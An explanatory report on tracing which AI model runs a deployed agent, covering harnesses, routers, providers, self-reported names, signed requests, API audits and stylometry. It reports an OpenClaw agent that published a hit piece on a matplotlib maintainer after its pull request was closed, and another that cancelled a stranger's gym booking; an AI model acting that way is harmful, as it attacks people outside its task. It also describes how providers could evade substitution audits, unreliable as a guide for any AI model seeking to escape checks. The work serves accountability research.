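# How to Find Out Which AI Models Run Deployed Autonomous Agents

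## What it means for a model to run an agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Someone sets a task, and the model picks a first step, reads the result and picks the next one, continuing for anywhere from seconds to days. Programming is the largest use so far. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributed nearly half of about a million sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) to software engineering.

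Agents also affect people who never chose to deal with one. A website owner, the maintainer of a code project or a regulator looking into a complaint may want to know which AI model was behind an action. They receive a form, a comment or a block of code, usually without the model's name. According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which covers 30 agent products as of the end of 2025, websites cannot verify agents' access, and most of the products depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Several layers of software and several companies can lie between a model and a website, so it helps to trace one action back through them.

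### One pull request, traced back

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub opened pull request 31132, a proposed change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes the change as a minor potential performance improvement, offered in response to an issue marked as suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request. The account, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post attacking him.

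The outermost layer is the site the agent visits, here GitHub, which records the account's comments, code and timestamps. On his site, The Shamblog, Shambaugh reported using those records to reconstruct a 59-hour stretch of activity, day and night, with the attack published eight hours in. This is decent evidence that software was at work, but it doesn't show which model the software used.

The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. Here it was OpenClaw, an open-source program that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. A language model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, in effect a request to run a particular command with particular arguments. Each time, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the transcript and sends the longer transcript back to the model. So OpenClaw, rather than the model, contacted GitHub, using GitHub's command-line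 program.

The harness also adds standing instructions to the transcript. MJ Rathbun's came from a file with instructions to have strong opinions, to swear where it fits and not to "stand down". Such instructions are part of the agent's configuration, which is everything that shapes its behaviour apart from the model's weights: the harness, instructions, tools, sampling settings (which control how random the choice of words is) and numerical precision.

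Knowing an agent's harness is not enough to identify its model, because one harness can work with several models. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) describes a layer in OpenClaw that can switch between GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen according to performance, cost or availability. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page where the research group Bau Lab introduces its own bots, lists one that runs on Claude and two that run on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

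The harness sends the transcript through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format in which one program makes requests of another. The transcript may go first to a router, such as OpenRouter, which takes requests in one format and passes them to many providers. Shambaugh's description of the case doesn't mention a router, and an operator can instead hold a separate account with each provider.

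The provider is the company or machine that runs the model and returns its output. It isn't always the model's developer. For example, customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic. The provider can also be the user's own computer if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained weights. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* shows how to connect OpenClaw to a model running this way. Providers usually measure and bill for usage in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

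At the bottom is the model version: one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that turn incoming tokens into outgoing ones. Here the trail goes cold. The person who had set the agent running, its operator, came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* relays the explanation. The operator had run OpenClaw on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and had switched between several models from several providers, so that no one company had the full picture. Shambaugh's account names none of the models. The operator then deleted the virtual machine and its server, leaving the agent's internals "unrecoverable", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*

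Sometimes it is easy to tell which model runs an agent. In August 2026 Willison quoted an agent that had cancelled a stranger's reservation on an Australian gym-booking site, and credited the words to "OpenClaw (running Opus 4.6)". OpenClaw is the harness and Opus 4.6 is the model, which is more information than most observers get.

### Hard cases

The phrase "the model that runs the agent" is clear when one set of weights produces every output and has its own name, but often neither condition is true.

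Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepts short names such as "opus", which point to whichever version Anthropic currently assigns to them. The examples in OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* likewise use names ending in "latest". An agent can therefore run on different weights next month even if its settings never change. Identifying the model correctly requires the full version identifier or, failing that, the product name and the date of the action. A product name can also cover more than weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as having safety classifiers, programs that can decline a request, and Mythos 5 as lacking them. If an agent on Fable 5 refuses something, the refusal may come from a classifier rather than the weights.

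Switching after a failure is messier, because three different layers can do it:

- The router. By default OpenRouter moves to the next model on the customer's list after any error, including downtime, a rate limit, an over-long input or a moderation refusal.
- The harness. OpenClaw's *Model failover* describes retries on the same model, then other stored logins for the same provider, then the next model on the list. The substitute serves only the current turn, and the next turn starts again from the selected model.
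- The provider. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option under which the API reruns a declined request on another Claude model. If the answer is already streaming out when the classifier steps in, the second model carries on from the first one's partial text.

With that last option, two models can write parts of the same paragraph. For about an hour afterwards, the API may also send the rest of the conversation straight to the substitute model. In this report, a correct answer names the served model, which is the one that produced the particular response in question. It separately lists the declared model, which is the one that the agent, its operator or its provider names. If two models produced the response, a correct answer names both and identifies the point where the second took over.

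Records of which model ran an agent often exist. The OpenRouter and Anthropic APIs both return the name of the model that answered, and Inspect, the testing software of UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), logs which model generated each response. But the APIs return that name to the harness, and nothing in the process passes it on to the website the agent visits. An API can also misreport the name.

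Delegation raises a different difficulty because several models work on one task by design. Claude Code hands searches of a codebase to a helper called Explore, which returns only a summary to the main model. When the main model is Fable, Explore runs on Opus for people who connect with a Claude subscription, and on Fable for people who connect through Amazon Bedrock. Before version 2.1.198, Explore always ran on Haiku, a cheaper model, according to an earlier edition of the Anthropic manual. A software update therefore changed which model searched the code, even though the user's chosen model stayed the same. Similarly, OpenClaw's *Models CLI* lists separate settings for the models that handle images and PDF files.

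For an agent that delegates, a correct answer should include the model that chose the action in question, along with the helpers and their jobs. "It runs on Fable" is acceptable shorthand for the main model, but it can mislead in an investigation because the main model may have acted on a helper's wrong summary.

A copy of a model can be fine-tuned or compressed. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. It changes the weights, so the result is a new model version, and a correct answer names both the tuned copy and the model it came from. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. For example, NVIDIA recommends running OpenClaw on its DGX Spark computer with a copy of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a four-bit format called NVFP4. Compression changes the stored numbers too, but it is more useful to count the result as the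 same version and report its precision, because rounding can change behaviour enough to make a test built on the full-size model unreliable. It can be hard to tell from a label which kind a copy is. NVIDIA describes its "agent-ready" models as tuned for tool calling and long sessions, and the copy's name does not show whether that tuning changed the weights.

A model can also be trained on another model's output, which is called distillation. Suppose a company collects a million of model A's answers and trains its own model B to imitate them. B may pick up A's turns of phrase, and may even give A's name when someone asks what it is. An agent built on B is still run by B, because B contains none of A's weights and A's developer cannot see what B does or switch it off. The resemblance to A is evidence of how B was trained, and a test that compares the agent only with A and a few of A's rivals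 will tend to misidentify B.

Finally, the operator may change models. rogs.me's *How I configured OpenClaw's multi model setup so you don't have to* (2026) describes a personal assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 until Anthropic restricted third-party use. The operator then rebuilt the setup around other models, with one for text and another for images. An assistant like this can seem the same to the people who deal with it after the change, because OpenClaw keeps its memory and personality files on the user's own machine, where they survive a change of model. Any statement about which model runs an agent should therefore include the date it applies to.

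### Three questions that look like one

People who ask "Which model is it?" may want to know one of three things. They may want to know which model runs a particular agent's account, now or over some period. They may want to know what fraction of a stated total (tokens, requests, agents, users or spending) belongs to a model. Or they may be asking about an incident and want to know which model produced the output that did the damage.

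The MJ Rathbun case shows how much these differ. If someone had tested the agent a week after the attack and proved that its replies came from model A, that would identify its model for that week. It would not show that A wrote the attack, because the operator kept switching models. If a log then showed that model B wrote the attack, it would still be unclear which model did most of the agent's work, or how common B is among agents. If A handled 60% of all tokens that OpenClaw agents used that month, A would be a reasonable first guess for any one of those agents, but this would not establish which model MJ Rathbun ran on.

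A model's share also depends on what you count. If nine agents run on model B and use a million tokens a day each, and a tenth runs on model A and uses 91 million, model A has 10% of the agents and 91% of the tokens. Real populations can be at least this uneven. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. Security researchers then found about 17,000 human owners behind them, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. A model's share of Moltbook accounts could therefore reflect the choices of a few owners with many accounts more than what people generally choose to run.

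The incident question also assumes, unlike the other two, that a model's choice led to the event. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human carried it out without an autonomous agent.

### Where an observer can stand

What an observer can learn depends on which layer they can inspect. In the table below, the network row follows from how encrypted connections work, and the other rows draw mostly on the cases above.

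| Observation point | What the evidence there shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visited site | Account name, text, code, clicks or commands, and their times | Served model, instructions, operator |
| Network between the agent and an API | Which service the agent contacts, when, and roughly how much data passes | The content; the model, if the service hosts many; everything, if the model runs locally |
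| Router | Requested model, the model reported as having answered, tokens, errors, paying account | Requests sent by other routes; what the harness did with the answer |
| Provider | The version it served, the text it received, the tool calls the model asked for | Whether the actions took effect; work done by other providers' models |
| Operator's machine | Instructions, memory, selected models, logs of each action | Proof of which weights a remote API used; anything the operator has edited or deleted |
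| Survey respondent | The models a person or company reports using, including private use that leaves no public trace | Silent fallbacks and helpers the respondent does not know about; everyone who did not reply |

The evidence in the provider's row is weaker than one might expect. Anthropic has no reliable way to group independent API requests into the sessions of one agent, so outside its own products it studied tool calls one at a time. It could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, so the results again depend on which total is chosen.

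The operator's machine holds the fullest record, but that record is also the easiest to lose. Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw shows AI agents don't need to be vertically integrated* points out that OpenClaw writes its logs to files on the user's device, which the user can read, edit and delete. The article presents this as a gain for privacy, along with the freedom to rotate between providers so that none builds a complete record. MJ Rathbun's operator rotated between providers in this way. As for surveys, the AI Agent Index gave companies four weeks to correct its entries about their products, and 23% had responded by publication.

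Identifying the model behind an incident usually requires records from two of these points, because the site has a record of the action and someone else has the model's name. In the matplotlib case, GitHub still has the times of the agent's actions, but the operator's server is gone, so the model providers are the remaining place to look. If one of their models generated the attack post word for word and the provider kept the output, a search for a sentence from the post would find it. Each provider would have to search its own traffic, and none would find anything if the model ran on the operator's own computer.

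## Names declared by agents and APIs, and how to check them

The quickest way to identify an agent's model is to read a name that someone has already supplied. Such names appear in at least five places, but most of them refer to something other than a model version.

| Where the name appears | Who writes it | Who else can change it | What it usually names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | The model | The operator or provider, by putting a name in the instructions | A company or model family |
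| User-agent header of a web request | The browser or harness | The operator | A browser or product |
| Commit trailer | The harness or the model | The operator, or anyone who rewrites the commit | A product, sometimes a model |
| Client field in an agent protocol | The harness | Anyone who can edit the harness | The harness and its version |
| Model field of an API response | The provider | Any router or reseller that passes the response on | A model version or an alias |

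A user-agent header is a line of text in which a program describes itself to each website it contacts. A commit is a saved set of changes to code, and a trailer is a labelled line at the end of its message. Claude Code, for example, adds a trailer crediting Claude as co-author unless the user turns this off, but a person can type the same line by hand. Editing a trailer later gives the commit a new identifier, so anyone with an earlier copy can notice the edit, but they can't tell from the identifier whether the original trailer was true.

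The most common agent protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting agents to tools. When a harness connects to a tool server, it sends its own name and version, which may identify it as Claude Code without identifying which Claude model it is running. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) found that 20 of 30 agent products supported MCP, and that nine of the 30 let users choose between models from different companies, so the harness's name may not even identify the model's developer.

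The model field of an API response comes closest to what an investigator wants, because it often holds a full version identifier. But the field is ordinary text, and any intermediary between the provider and the harness can rewrite it.

### Asking the model for its name

In *CAPTA*, a paper mainly about challenge questions that reveal an agent's model, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) first asked 25 models "What model are you?" through their APIs. They collected ten answers from each model and sorted all 250 by hand. Only 20 answers (8.0%) gave the exact model. Gemini-3.7-Flash and MiniMax-M3 identified themselves exactly every time, and the other 23 models never did.

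Most of the other answers were vague. Another 12.8% gave the right generation or series, and 43.6% gave only the right company or family. Four of Alibaba's Qwen models answered just "Qwen" in 39 of 40 replies. The remaining 35.6% were wrong, with 10.4% naming a different model from the same company and 25.2% naming another company. Asking again won't necessarily expose a wrong answer, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini", an OpenAI model, ten times out of ten, and Claude-Sonnet-5 answered "GPT-5" just as consistently.

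A model can give the wrong name because it has no way to look up its own. The provider's software uses the name in an API request to select the weights, but need not include that name in the text the model reads. The model answers with whatever name its training and instructions make likely. Much of its training text predates its release, and web text since late 2022 includes many conversations in which ChatGPT introduces itself. Developers can correct this with further training, but if their examples mention only the company or model family, the model will learn only that company or family name. The Qwen answers fit this explanation.

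Distillation could also lead a model to give a competitor's name. The wrong name alone isn't enough to identify the cause, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answer doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained it on OpenAI's output.

Chat products usually avoid the problem by putting the name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. An operator can use the same method to make an agent give any name.

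A wrong answer about which model an agent runs on can still help identify the model if the observer has recorded how each candidate responds to the same question. If one candidate always outputs "gpt-4o-mini" and the others almost never do, that answer is strong evidence for that candidate, even if its real name is different. This works only if the agent's instructions don't supply a name, which an outside observer usually can't check.

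### Signed web requests

The user-agent header is no more dependable than the model's own answer. When Willison inspected a request from ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, the header identified it as Chrome. This need not be deceptive. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent may be using Chrome's engine and may need to identify itself as Chrome for pages to display properly. Anyone can also copy another agent's header.

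Some companies publish the internet addresses their agents use, so a site can check a request's address against the list. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 products had both a stable user-agent and published addresses. Six used Chrome-like headers and home or local addresses, which makes them hard to tell from people. Agents also often run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to someone else, which makes address lists less reliable.

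Willison's request also carried a signature. It used HTTP Message Signatures, a general web standard from 2024, in a version for automated traffic called Web Bot Auth. The procedure in Meunier and Major's draft is as follows:

1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. Before sending a request, the agent's software lists the parts that the signature will cover. These must include the site it is contacting and the address of the public key. It adds a creation time, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a tag marking the signature as Web Bot Auth.
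3. The software computes a signature from these items with the private key. It sends the request with three extra headers, which hold the signature, the list of what it covers and the address of the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy from an earlier visit.
5. The site checks the signature against the request as it arrived. The check fails if someone changed a covered part or signed with a different key.

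A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts. This stops a stranger from posing as ChatGPT agent just by copying its headers, which is why the ticket seller SeatGeek checks the agent's signatures. But according to Meunier and Major, a signature doesn't establish who operates the agent or whether the request is authorised.

The signature may also cover less than a site owner expects. The one Willison saw covered the site, the type of request and the page's path, but not the body of the request, which would contain any comment or completed form. The draft makes covering the body optional. A site that kept such a signature with an abusive comment could show that the key's holder had signed a request to that page, but not that the request contained the comment. The signature was also valid for one hour, and someone who captured the request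 could reuse it during that time.

A signed request doesn't have to include the model's name. A company could add a header naming the model and sign that too, but this would prove only that the company had made the declaration. The signature usually identifies a product or a company. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, runs a directory whose entry *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and notes that end users may control the agent.

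Sometimes the signature comes from the company that supplies the agent's browser. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes agents that use remote browsers rented from companies such as Browserbase. These companies' customers may be running many different models, so the signature alone doesn't show which model an agent uses.

Adoption is growing from a low base. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index that signed its requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports findings by the bot-detection company DataDome that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October 2026, but that few carried a signature by the end of the month. Web Bot Auth is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published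 its version in September 2026.

Newer work aims to show more about the user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that a website sees the intermediary and not the person it acts for. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a Hashed User ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. The ID doesn't identify the model, because two requests from the same account can come from different models.

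### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

An operator's logs may record the model name that an API returned with every response. To check that name, an auditor needs to send requests to the API directly. The operator or a cooperating investigator can do this, but a website that the agent visits can't. The auditor also needs a trustworthy reference copy of the model, which is the published weights for an open-weight model or the developer's own API for a closed one.

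The auditor sends the same prompts to both and checks whether the answers could plausibly have come from the same model. A single answer is not enough, because a model's output is partly random.

Suppose the prompt asks for one word to complete "My favourite colour is". Ten runs of the reference give "blue" nine times and "green" once. Ten requests to the API give "blue" three times and "green" seven times, a difference of six blues. If both sets came from the same model, the labels "reference" and "API" would be arbitrary. So the auditor pools all 20 answers and considers every way of dividing them into two groups of ten. There are 184,756 ways, and in 3,652 of them the groups differ by six or more blues. The p-value is 3,652 divided by 184,756, or about 0.02.

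This means two samples from the same model would differ this much about 2% of the time. The 2% is not the chance that the API is honest, which also depends on how common substitution is. An auditor who had chosen the usual threshold of 0.05 would reject the idea that the two sources are the same.

Sample size matters. If the API had said "blue" seven times, the p-value would have been 0.58 and the auditor would have learned almost nothing. With 100 answers from each source in the same proportions (90 blues against 70), the p-value would be below 0.001.

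Longer answers need a different measure, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they match. The distance between the API and the reference is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the API sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two samples. It is near zero when both samples come from the same model. The p-value can be calculated by reshuffling the answers, as with the colours, but with a random selection of shuffles instead of all of them.

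Gao and colleagues first tried this in cases where they knew which model was running. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked copies at a median rate of 77.4%. In a harder version that compared text character by character, it detected every swap between different models except within Meta's Llama family, where the rate for some pairs was about 75%.

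In tests of 31 commercial API services (endpoints) for Llama models in summer 2024, 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The services may have changed since, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. But the problem wasn't confined to obscure resellers, as Amazon's service was among those with the most failures.

### Shadow APIs

The risk is greater with resellers that don't say where their answers come from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. They sell access to closed models such as GPT-5, often to people in countries where the developers don't offer them. A customer typically changes the web address in their code and keeps the official model name, so "GPT-5" still appears in the code and in any paper based on it.

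Starting from code published with conference papers, Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in use across 187 papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints.

The main tool was LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds which model in a reference database gives the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the model the service claimed to sell. At another three, the name matched, but the answers were unusually far from the official model's. For instance, two services answered requests for DeepSeek-Reasoner with what looked like output from DeepSeek-Chat, which is cheaper to run and doesn't reason at length before answering.

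To measure errors, the team built six endpoints, three serving the declared model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the declared model 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. For Model Equality Testing, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%. If LLMmap's 3% rate held for the real services, it would produce on average fewer than one false flag in 24, so error alone is very unlikely to explain the 11 it flagged.

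LLMmap is less reliable at identifying the specific substitute, because it can only match a model to one on its list, even when the true model isn't there. At two services, the closest match for GPT-5 was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but the match was poor, with distances of 20.88 and 23.50, compared with 13.14 for the official GPT-5. Those endpoints also scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

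Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tests. That seems unlikely here, because Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved only 3.33% of the same problems. It seems more likely that the services used a stronger model missing from the list, or sent different requests to different models.

A few of the mismatches also make little sense as fraud, because a reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer paid for. One service that claimed to sell GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and another that claimed to sell GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o. The 45.83% is best read as the share of endpoints whose declared name failed a check, in a small sample of popular services, not as a rate of deliberate cheating.

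### Comparing choices of tools

Tests that compare text are less reliable for agents. Many providers add hidden instructions before the customer's request, and these change the wording of answers even when the model is the one advertised. Some APIs also return no text when the model calls a tool.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares tool calls, because models have stable habits in which tool they pick. Each of its 20 test situations gives the model a neutral request and several tools that do the same job. For example, the model is asked to schedule a meeting and has three ways to create a calendar event. The auditor makes each request 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools, and records the proportion of responses that call each tool, call none, or contain a badly formed call.

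The rest works like the colour example. The distance is the sum of squared differences between the two sets of proportions, and the p-value comes from 1,000 random reshuffles within each situation. An audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar. Using half as many situations would work almost as well, but cutting the samples to five per situation lowers the detection rate from 100% to about 66%.

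In tests on 36 open-weight models, AgentProv and Model Equality Testing both distinguished all 630 pairs, and neither wrongly separated a model from itself. This result therefore doesn't favour tool calls over text.

The team then gave each of five models three different system prompts and compared the results with those from the same model without a prompt. The weights never changed, so every alarm was false. AgentProv raised a false alarm in one of 15 trials (7%), and Model Equality Testing did so in ten (67%). Even a system prompt of a single space triggered a false alarm from Model Equality Testing for three of the five models. The exact rates may not carry over to the models that run most agents, because there were only 15 trials and all five models were very small, with fewer than two billion parameters.

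Larger models behave differently from one another. AgentProv told apart all 36 pairs of nine closed OpenAI models. It also found no difference between each model on OpenAI's API and the same model on OpenRouter, which is weak evidence that OpenRouter labels these models correctly.

The results for open-weight models on OpenRouter were harder to interpret. Of nine endpoints, seven passed AgentProv and only one passed Model Equality Testing. The team then checked the token counts that APIs report for billing. If an auditor sends 40 tokens and the API consistently counts 65, the provider has probably inserted 25. Five of the nine endpoints had such a surplus, and four of those five passed AgentProv. This supports the idea that hidden instructions caused the failures on Model Equality Testing. But nobody outside the providers knows which models were running, so AgentProv may also have missed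 some real changes.

### What a mismatch can mean

A failed test shows that two sources of output differ, but a different model is only one possible cause. The size of the difference doesn't identify the cause either. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the output of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Yet Perplexity's answers looked like less varied versions of Llama's, which could result from different sampling settings.

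Compression is easier to investigate when the weights are public, because an auditor can run the model at several levels of precision and compare the API's output with each. Gao and colleagues did a simple version of this, counting an API as different only if it matched neither the full-precision model nor a 16-bit copy. If an API matches neither of these but does match a four-bit copy, compression is the likely explanation. Outsiders can't make compressed copies of a closed model, so they may not be able to tell whether its API is serving a compressed copy, a fine-tuned copy or a similar but cheaper model.

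Settings can also change an agent's abilities without changing which model it appears to run. All three shadow APIs passed the LLMmap check for Gemini-2.5-flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on the official API to about 37% on the shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model could reason before answering. If so, the declared name was correct but could still mislead an investigator, who might fail to reproduce an agent's mistake on the official API and wrongly conclude that a different model had made it.

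A provider can sometimes pass a test while sending only some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. When Wang and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, AgentProv detected the substitution when 40% of requests went to the real model, but not when 50% did. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, 40% was enough to pass. A provider that recognised the test questions could use the advertised model only for those, although auditors can make this harder by keeping some questions private and replacing them often.

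Such mixing matters most when someone is trying to identify the model behind a single action. If an API's response to a request that caused harm lists GPT-4o as the model, even an audit on the same day can't confirm that GPT-4o handled that request, because an API that sent half its traffic to GPT-4o-mini could also have passed the audit.

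## Identifying models from the text and code agents write

Even an agent that never names its model leaves writing behind, such as comments, emails, commit messages and code. Stylometry, which literary scholars have long used on disputed works, measures writing style to work out who wrote something. Outside observers can use it without access to the agent or its API, because it requires only the agent's text and samples from each model that might have written it.

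### Turning style into numbers

A stylometric test starts by counting features of a text, such as words, pairs of words, short sequences of characters, punctuation marks or formatting like bullet points. The analyst divides the counts by the length of the text to get rates, then weights the rates so that very common words don't dominate. The analyst then compares the result with samples from each candidate model.

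Here is a small example with invented figures, in uses per 1,000 words:

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Typical variation between texts | Unknown text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 60 | 45 | 10 | 50 |
| "such as" | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| "according to" | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without weights, the unknown text differs from both models by a total of 10 (10 + 0 + 0 for model A and 5 + 3 + 2 for model B). But texts often differ by 10 in their use of "the". Dividing each difference by the typical variation for that feature gives a distance of 1 from model A (1 + 0 + 0) and 4 from model B (0.5 + 1.5 + 2), so A is the better match.

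Like LLMmap, this method always picks the nearest candidate, even if a third model wrote the text. Short texts are also a problem. In a 50-word comment, model A would use "such as" 0.2 times on average and model B 0.05 times, so most comments from either model wouldn't contain it.

Real classifiers therefore use far more features. A common weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer texts. The classifier then learns from labelled samples how strongly each feature points to each model. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues found in *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* that even simple classifiers of this kind, using word sequences and parts of speech, can reliably separate human from machine text. Another option is to fine-tune a language model to predict the source without hand-picked features.

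### How well it works on chat models

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model to the same prompts, trained the classifiers on 10,000 and tested them on the other 1,000. A fine-tuned language model identified the right source 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple classifier using TF-IDF on words and pairs of words was right 85.5% of the time.

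Much of the signal is in word choice. Accuracy was still 88.9% after punctuation was removed and the words were shuffled. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on" and used "the" less often than the other models. Formatting also helps. Accuracy was 73.1% when all the text was replaced with a placeholder, leaving only headings, bold type, lists and similar formatting.

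The team also used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the answers. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after reduction to a one-paragraph summary. Wording alone can't explain these results, so the models' answers must also differ in content. But in each case the team trained a new classifier on answers rewritten in the same way. An investigator usually doesn't know whether another model has rewritten an agent's text, or which one, so their accuracy will probably be lower.

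Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Accuracy in distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. *AICD Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting AI-written code, argues for identifying model families rather than individual models, because there are now too many models.

### Why models have a style, and how they lose it

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and using those probabilities to pick one. Two models trained on different mixtures of text, and then on different examples of good answers, will assign slightly different probabilities. These differences add up over a few hundred tokens. In Sun and colleagues' tests, accuracy in identifying the model rose with the length of the text until about 256 tokens and then levelled off.

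The later stage of training seems to strongly affect how easily models can be told apart. Sun and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, before either had been trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned both on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned two identical copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

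Distilled models are therefore a serious source of error, and so are models the classifier wasn't trained on. When the team left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A classifier trained on last year's models will also confidently misidentify this year's unless it can reject all the candidates.

### Code written on request

Code offers extra features, including variable names, indentation, bracket placement, the number of comments and program structure. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, collected 32,000 C programs from eight models. Their classifier picked the right model from five candidates 95.4% of the time and distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

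The task gets harder with more candidates. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) used 50,000 programs from 20 models. It reports its main classifier's accuracy as 88.5% in the summary and 85.95% in the results table, compared with 5% for guessing. Simpler classifiers using TF-IDF ranged from 48% to 76%. The main classifier's accuracy fell only to 83.61% when software systematically shortened the names in the code, so the classifier was not relying mainly on names.

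These results are good, but they come from a closed set of models writing complete programs from scratch. A coding agent more often changes a few lines of an existing project and follows the style already there, which leaves less room for the model's own habits.

Accuracy can also be high just because most of the examples belong to one class. Entrants in the SemEval-2026 Task 13 competition had to attribute code to a human or to one of ten model families. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports 88.4% accuracy for one system, but 88.4% of the examples were written by humans, so answering "human" every time would have scored the same.

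A better measure here is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of items given a label that belong to that class) with recall (the share of items in a class that get its label). Macro F1 averages this score over all the classes, counting rare ones as much as common ones. The system's macro F1 was 0.086, and always answering "human" would give about 0.085. Giving rare classes more weight in training raised the score to 0.345, which is still poor.

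### Pull requests: the model or the product?

Pull requests come closer to what agents do in practice. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied 33,580 of them from five products: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A classifier using 41 features of the commit messages, descriptions, code and timing had an average F1 score of 97.2%, weighted by class size. Codex made up 64.9% of the data, so always answering "Codex" would have been right nearly two-thirds of the time. The classifier identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests, which were 1.4% of the total.

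The labels identify products, and one product, such as Cursor, can run models from several companies. Many of the clues also come from the product. Claude Code adds its trailer, and Copilot opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". These signs are useful for counting products. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) used trailers, links and company-controlled accounts to label 2.8 million pull requests. But such signs give little evidence of which model was running.

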